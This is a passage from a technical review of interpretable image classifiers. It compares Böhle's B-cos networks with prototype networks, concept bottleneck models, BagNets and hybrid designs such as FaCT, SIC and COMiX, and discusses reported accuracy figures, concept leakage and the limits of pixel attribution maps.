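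Other maps of the same output are just as complete. The gradient of this unit is (0.984, −0.288), and multiplying it by the input gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. This map does show the second feature lowering the output. A third rule could divide the output in proportion to the squares of the inputs, giving 0.65 and 1.15. That rule produces a complete map for any function, so the map doesn't show how the function works.

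Adding up correctly is therefore weak evidence for a map. Böhle's better argument is that W(x) is built from the multiplications the network performed, with weights that training has aligned with the input. In a bias-free ReLU network the gradient gives the same map, but in a B-cos network the two differ, and Böhle's choice does better in experiments. Wang and colleagues compared the two on the same B-cos BERT, using a text version of the grid pointing game with news articles. The built-in map scored 88% and Input×Gradient scored 48%.

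Böhle would not count the single-unit example as an error, because he treats relevance and sensitivity to change as separate questions. But people who use explanations often want to know how changing the input would affect the output. A doctor may ask whether the diagnosis would stand without a particular shadow on the scan, and a contribution map is not guaranteed to show this.

In practice it may often give a good one. Wang and colleagues hid the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. On news articles, it fell by an average of 64 points with the built-in maps of B-cos BERT and by 58 with LIME, the best post-hoc method on the same model. When they kept only the top-ranked words, the probability was slightly higher than with the full text. The single unit behaves the same way when it loses its second feature, possibly for a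 similar reason.

The summary also does not explain how the network computed W(x). This matters most in transformers, whose attention layers calculate from the image how much each patch should draw on every other patch. W(x) includes the resulting attention scores as fixed numbers. A patch could therefore direct the network's attention towards the bird's head without that effect being counted in the patch's contribution.

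*FaCT* (2025) partly opens up the calculation by combining B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's numbers as a small set of active concepts. A user can then trace a logit back to concepts, and each concept back to the image. This splits one long summary of the calculation into shorter ones, but the matrix used in each is still unexplained.

Böhle himself left other questions open in 2024. He proposed trying the approach on object detection and image segmentation, and putting small interpretable classifiers on top of large ordinary networks. He considers B-cos networks a many-layered relative of an older design, the radial basis function network, whose units respond to inputs close to a stored pattern. Single-layer versions of the older design are harder to fool with deliberately altered images and less confident about unfamiliar ones, but Böhle has yet to establish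 whether B-cos networks share these advantages. He also wanted studies with people to find out how best to present W(x) for a particular use, such as checking a diagnosis.

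## Comparison with prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks are popular alternatives to Böhle's designs. Like a B-cos network, both compute each logit as a sum of terms that a user can inspect. The terms come from similarities to stored examples in a prototype network, scores for named concepts in a concept bottleneck, and individual pixels in a B-cos network. In all three, the explanation shows exactly how the terms produce the logit, but not how the network computed the terms.

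### Three explanations of one woodpecker

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, on which most later prototype networks build. They trained it on CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Given a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet computes the woodpecker logit in three steps.

1. An ordinary deep network, such as a ResNet-34, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
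2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with its prototypes, which are lists of the same length, ten for each species. The similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. Only the best-matching cell counts. The woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against one prototype and its wing scored 4.392 against another.
3. A linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

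During training, the researchers replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. They can then display it as a picture, so a user sees the woodpecker's head next to the head it supposedly resembles. A species' own prototypes start with a weight of 1. At that weight, the head and wing add 6.499 + 4.392 = 10.891 to the logit. This sum is exact, but the user can't tell from it why the head scored 6.499, because that depends on the ordinary network in the first step. Across six base networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 2.9 points higher and 3.5 points lower than the ordinary version's.

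In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used named attributes instead of stored examples. To classify a bird, a deep network first scores 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a linear layer then predicts the species from these scores alone. Training requires people to label the attributes as well as the species.

Suppose the model gives the woodpecker photograph a score of 0.2 for "striped wings", on a scale from 0 to 1, and this attribute has a weight of 3 for the red-bellied woodpecker. The attribute then contributes 0.6 to the logit. A birdwatcher who sees the stripes can change the score to 1, which raises the contribution to 3 and the logit by 2.4. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. Before any correction, their best version misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary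 network. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, it did slightly better than the ordinary network. Here too, the explanation is exact only from the scores onward and doesn't show how the model arrived at 0.2.

A B-cos network would explain the same photograph by giving each pixel a share of the woodpecker logit. Because the pixels are the network's input, these shares account for every layer, although the resulting map treats the weights as fixed for that image.

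Böhle accepts that the last step of a prototype network is exact, but objects that "the DNN [deep neural network] responsible for extracting the prototypes remains unexplained". He adds that the network's measure of similarity often differs from a person's. He considers concept bottlenecks closely related, and the first objection applies to them too. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers call ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes stand for meaningful parts of the data, which is the reason Böhle disputes.

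### BagNets and self-explaining networks

BagNets, by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, are closer to Böhle's design than prototype networks or concept bottlenecks are. They score small patches of the image independently and add up the scores. Each patch's contribution is exact and can't depend on anything outside the patch, but the design doesn't explain how the network scored the patch. Böhle changes the network's layers instead of limiting them to small patches, so he gets contributions for single pixels and the network can still use the whole image.

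The restriction can reduce accuracy substantially. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, a BagNet labelled 62.3% correctly, a B-cos network 85.5% and an ordinary network 87.2%.

Self-explaining neural networks (SENNs) also compute W(x)x, but they use a separate, ordinary deep network to produce W(x). Böhle objects that this network is a black box, whereas a B-cos network builds W(x) layer by layer from simple operations. The difference is one of degree, because a B-cos map doesn't show how the network computed the scaling factors in W(x) either.

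### Do the prototypes match what people see?

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet's similarity scores could be manipulated. They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and then added noise to test images, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, which is too little for people to see. They chose the noise so that a prototype of a bird's head would match some other part of the bird. In one example, the network still identified the species correctly but matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

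Deliberate noise can mislead most neural networks, so this experiment reveals little about ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if they came from different sources. For these species, similarity scores fell sharply when a test photograph was uncompressed, even though people can barely tell the two versions apart. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the network had learned to use traces of the compression, even though the explanation still showed one bird part resembling another.

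A B-cos map might not have revealed the problem either, since the traces lie on the same pixels as the feathers. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but do not reject them. They found that training on altered images made the scores more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Böhle cites HIVE, the 2022 user study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues that also supports his claim about misplaced trust. By his account, the study found that the similarities ProtoPNet identified often did not match people's own judgements. He also cites it among studies in which explanations failed to help people predict a model's behaviour on complex tasks, which is a problem for explanations in general, not only for prototypes.

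ProtoPNet's heatmaps may also misplace the part of the image that matched a prototype. To make a heatmap, ProtoPNet enlarges a 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. This assumes that a cell in the top-left corner describes the top-left of the picture, but in a deep network a cell can depend on most or all of the image. Wolf and colleagues summarise earlier theoretical work by Wolf and others, which showed that positions in the grid are not guaranteed to correspond to positions in the image, either for ProtoPNet or for several of its successors.

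Wolf and colleagues also tested the explanations on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of five parts that researchers can remove or swap. One score measures whether the parts with the highest attribution are the ones whose removal lowers the output most. ProtoPNet scored 0.24 out of 1, a B-cos network 0.69 and a BagNet 0.76. A second score measures whether the explanation responds properly to the class, and here ProtoPNet scored 0.46, B-cos 0.89 and BagNet 0.99. ProtoPNet was better than B-cos at ignoring the background, scoring 1.00 against 0.87. These results favour Böhle's design over ProtoPNet, but BagNet scored higher than B-cos on all three measures.

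*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype after ProtoPNet has learned it. This may well help users, but it adds a post-hoc step to a design meant to avoid one.

### Do the concepts mean what their names suggest?

Concept bottlenecks have a similar problem, called leakage. The concept scores carry information about the answer that the concept names do not express. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that the last layer can then rely on this information, which makes the concepts less meaningful and correcting them less effective. Proposed remedies include training the concept predictor separately from the last layer and rounding each score to yes or no.

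On the CUB bird photographs, neither training a model only to predict attributes nor rounding its scores seems to be enough to keep extra information about the species out of those scores. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that their best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time from the attributes that a person had marked for each photograph. But when they trained a ResNet-50 only to predict attributes, its scores were enough to identify the species 72% of the time. Rounding the scores in a standard concept bottleneck lowered species accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

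Much of the trouble comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues reduced noise by giving every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A red-bellied woodpecker is therefore labelled as having striped wings even if a branch hides them. Saralajew and colleagues found that these shared labels agree with people's judgements of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that predicted only what was visible would match the labels about as often, but Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. The easiest way to reach 97% is to recognise the species and infer its attributes.

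The score for "striped wings" may therefore come from the woodpecker's head, and the last layer may have learned to treat that score as general evidence for the species. Correcting the score to 1 would then have an effect that does not match what the birdwatcher saw. Saralajew and colleagues tested where the scores came from, although they did not test corrections directly.

They replaced the ResNet-50 with a BagNet, which sees only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so that they could trace each score to a patch without a heatmap method. The species information in the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, with the shared labels, the top-scoring patch lay near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, and the model often used the head as a stand-in for the body. With labels made for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

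They also tested a concept embedding model, a variant that stores a longer list of numbers for each concept. Blurring the part of the bird that an attribute describes lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone reading the scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already suggested the same conclusion. Its heatmaps for attributes such as wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird. They were produced post hoc, so by Böhle's standards they are weaker evidence than the BagNet's patches.

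An honest concept model could exceed the 37.5% figure. Only one online worker labelled each photograph, and a network may detect shades of an attribute that a yes-or-no label misses. Saralajew and colleagues also accept Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. The shortcut through shared labels is also not available in every dataset. For the knee X-rays, doctors assessed the concepts in each image, so two knees with the same grade could have different concept labels.

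### What a pixel map lacks

The argument for prototypes and concepts is that a pixel map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Chen and colleagues make this point about methods that highlight parts of an image, which can mark a woodpecker's head but can't show earlier examples of similar heads. Wolf and colleagues cite several user studies in which people found explanations by example the easiest to understand.

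*FaCT* gives a case where this matters for a B-cos network. The network labelled a basketball photograph as volleyball, and the contribution maps for the two labels did not make clear why. Splitting the logits into concepts made the reason clearer by showing that a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to both labels.

Adding a vocabulary of concepts after training is also hard. Koh and colleagues used a linear classifier to try to read the ten medical concepts for the knee X-rays out of networks that had not explicitly learned them. The typical error was 0.68 for both an ordinary network and a SENN, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the concept bottlenecks.

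A B-cos map also gives the user nothing to correct. The birdwatcher can see that the network ignored the wing but has no score to change. Böhle's thesis does offer a way to correct the network as a whole, by training its explanations to match regions people have marked. This can make a network more robust when conditions change, but it requires more training and doesn't help with the photograph at hand.

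A user who wants to check a decision in familiar terms, or overrule part of it, has good reason to prefer a concept bottleneck if the concepts mean what their names suggest, but because of leakage they may not.

### Combining the approaches

Böhle proposed in his thesis that prototype networks and concept bottlenecks might benefit from more interpretable feature extractors, such as his own. Later designs have tried this, and he also co-authored a concept bottleneck that keeps an ordinary feature extractor.

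*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) builds a concept bottleneck from concepts that a network already has. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the output of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, into concepts, and names each one with the closest match among 20,000 common English words. A linear layer then predicts the label from these concepts, so each concept's contribution to the logit is exact. CLIP itself stays unexplained, so Böhle's objection applies to this paper, which he co-wrote.

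The names can also mislead. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, concepts for bridges got names such as "prague" and "lisbon".

This design does allow useful corrections. Rao and colleagues trained a model of this kind on photographs in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the background was enough to tell them apart. They then removed all concepts unrelated to birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land. It fell by less than two points on the combinations seen in training.

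SIC, by Wolf and colleagues, combines a B-cos network with whole training images as examples, three for each class in their experiments. The logit is the sum of the new image's similarities to these examples, plus a constant. B-cos maps show which pixels in the new image produced each similarity and which parts of each example matter, so a user can check whether the network compared the right parts of the images. Apart from the constant, the logit can be divided exactly into contributions from individual pixels.

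Wolf and colleagues offer a proof that B-cos explanations satisfy six standard axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if changing a single feature changes the output, that feature receives a non-zero contribution. The proof treats W(x) as fixed, but W(x) can change with the feature. The B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) from the previous section is a counterexample, because its second feature affects the output but receives a contribution of zero.

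*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a B-cos network. Mario Fritz, one of Böhle's doctoral advisers, is a co-author. COMiX selects a few features typical of a class, finds the training images with the closest value for each, and classifies the new image by a vote over their labels. The user sees matching regions in the new image and the training images. The maps for these features and the vote count are exact. However, COMiX first compares all the features to get a provisional label, which determines the features it selects, and the matching regions do not explain that step.

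The table gives accuracy for these three designs. The ordinary model for Discover-then-Name is a linear classifier on CLIP's output.

| Design and test | Ordinary model | B-cos network | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 73.3% | – | 72.9% |
| Discover-then-Name, ImageNet, transformer | 80.2% | – | 79.5% |
| SIC, dog breeds, ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
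| SIC, everyday objects, ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| COMiX, bird species, transformer | 79.6% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| COMiX, ImageNet, transformer | 78.9% | 77.8% | 74.3% |

Discover-then-Name loses little accuracy here but explains the least of the computation. SIC and COMiX explain more of it, but on the harder tasks they lose accuracy beyond what the B-cos network had already lost.

*FaCT*, the B-cos network with built-in sparse autoencoders, comes closest to what Böhle proposed. It computes the label only from its concepts, and it gives the exact contribution of each pixel to a concept and of each concept to the logit. Its ImageNet accuracy is less than 3 points below that of the original B-cos network. Deleting the concepts with the largest contributions lowered the logit faster than deleting the concepts ranked highest under earlier measures of importance.

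In a study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than the B-cos network's own internal features. They saw example images for each concept, sometimes with pixel maps. The maps raised the rating by about half a point out of five on average for concepts from early layers that were hard to interpret from the images alone.

FaCT does not name its concepts, though. When the researchers applied a separate naming tool, it labeled a concept for limbs "flexible" and one for a person in a shirt "rugby". The concepts' contributions are exact, but a user who relied on the names could still misunderstand the decision.
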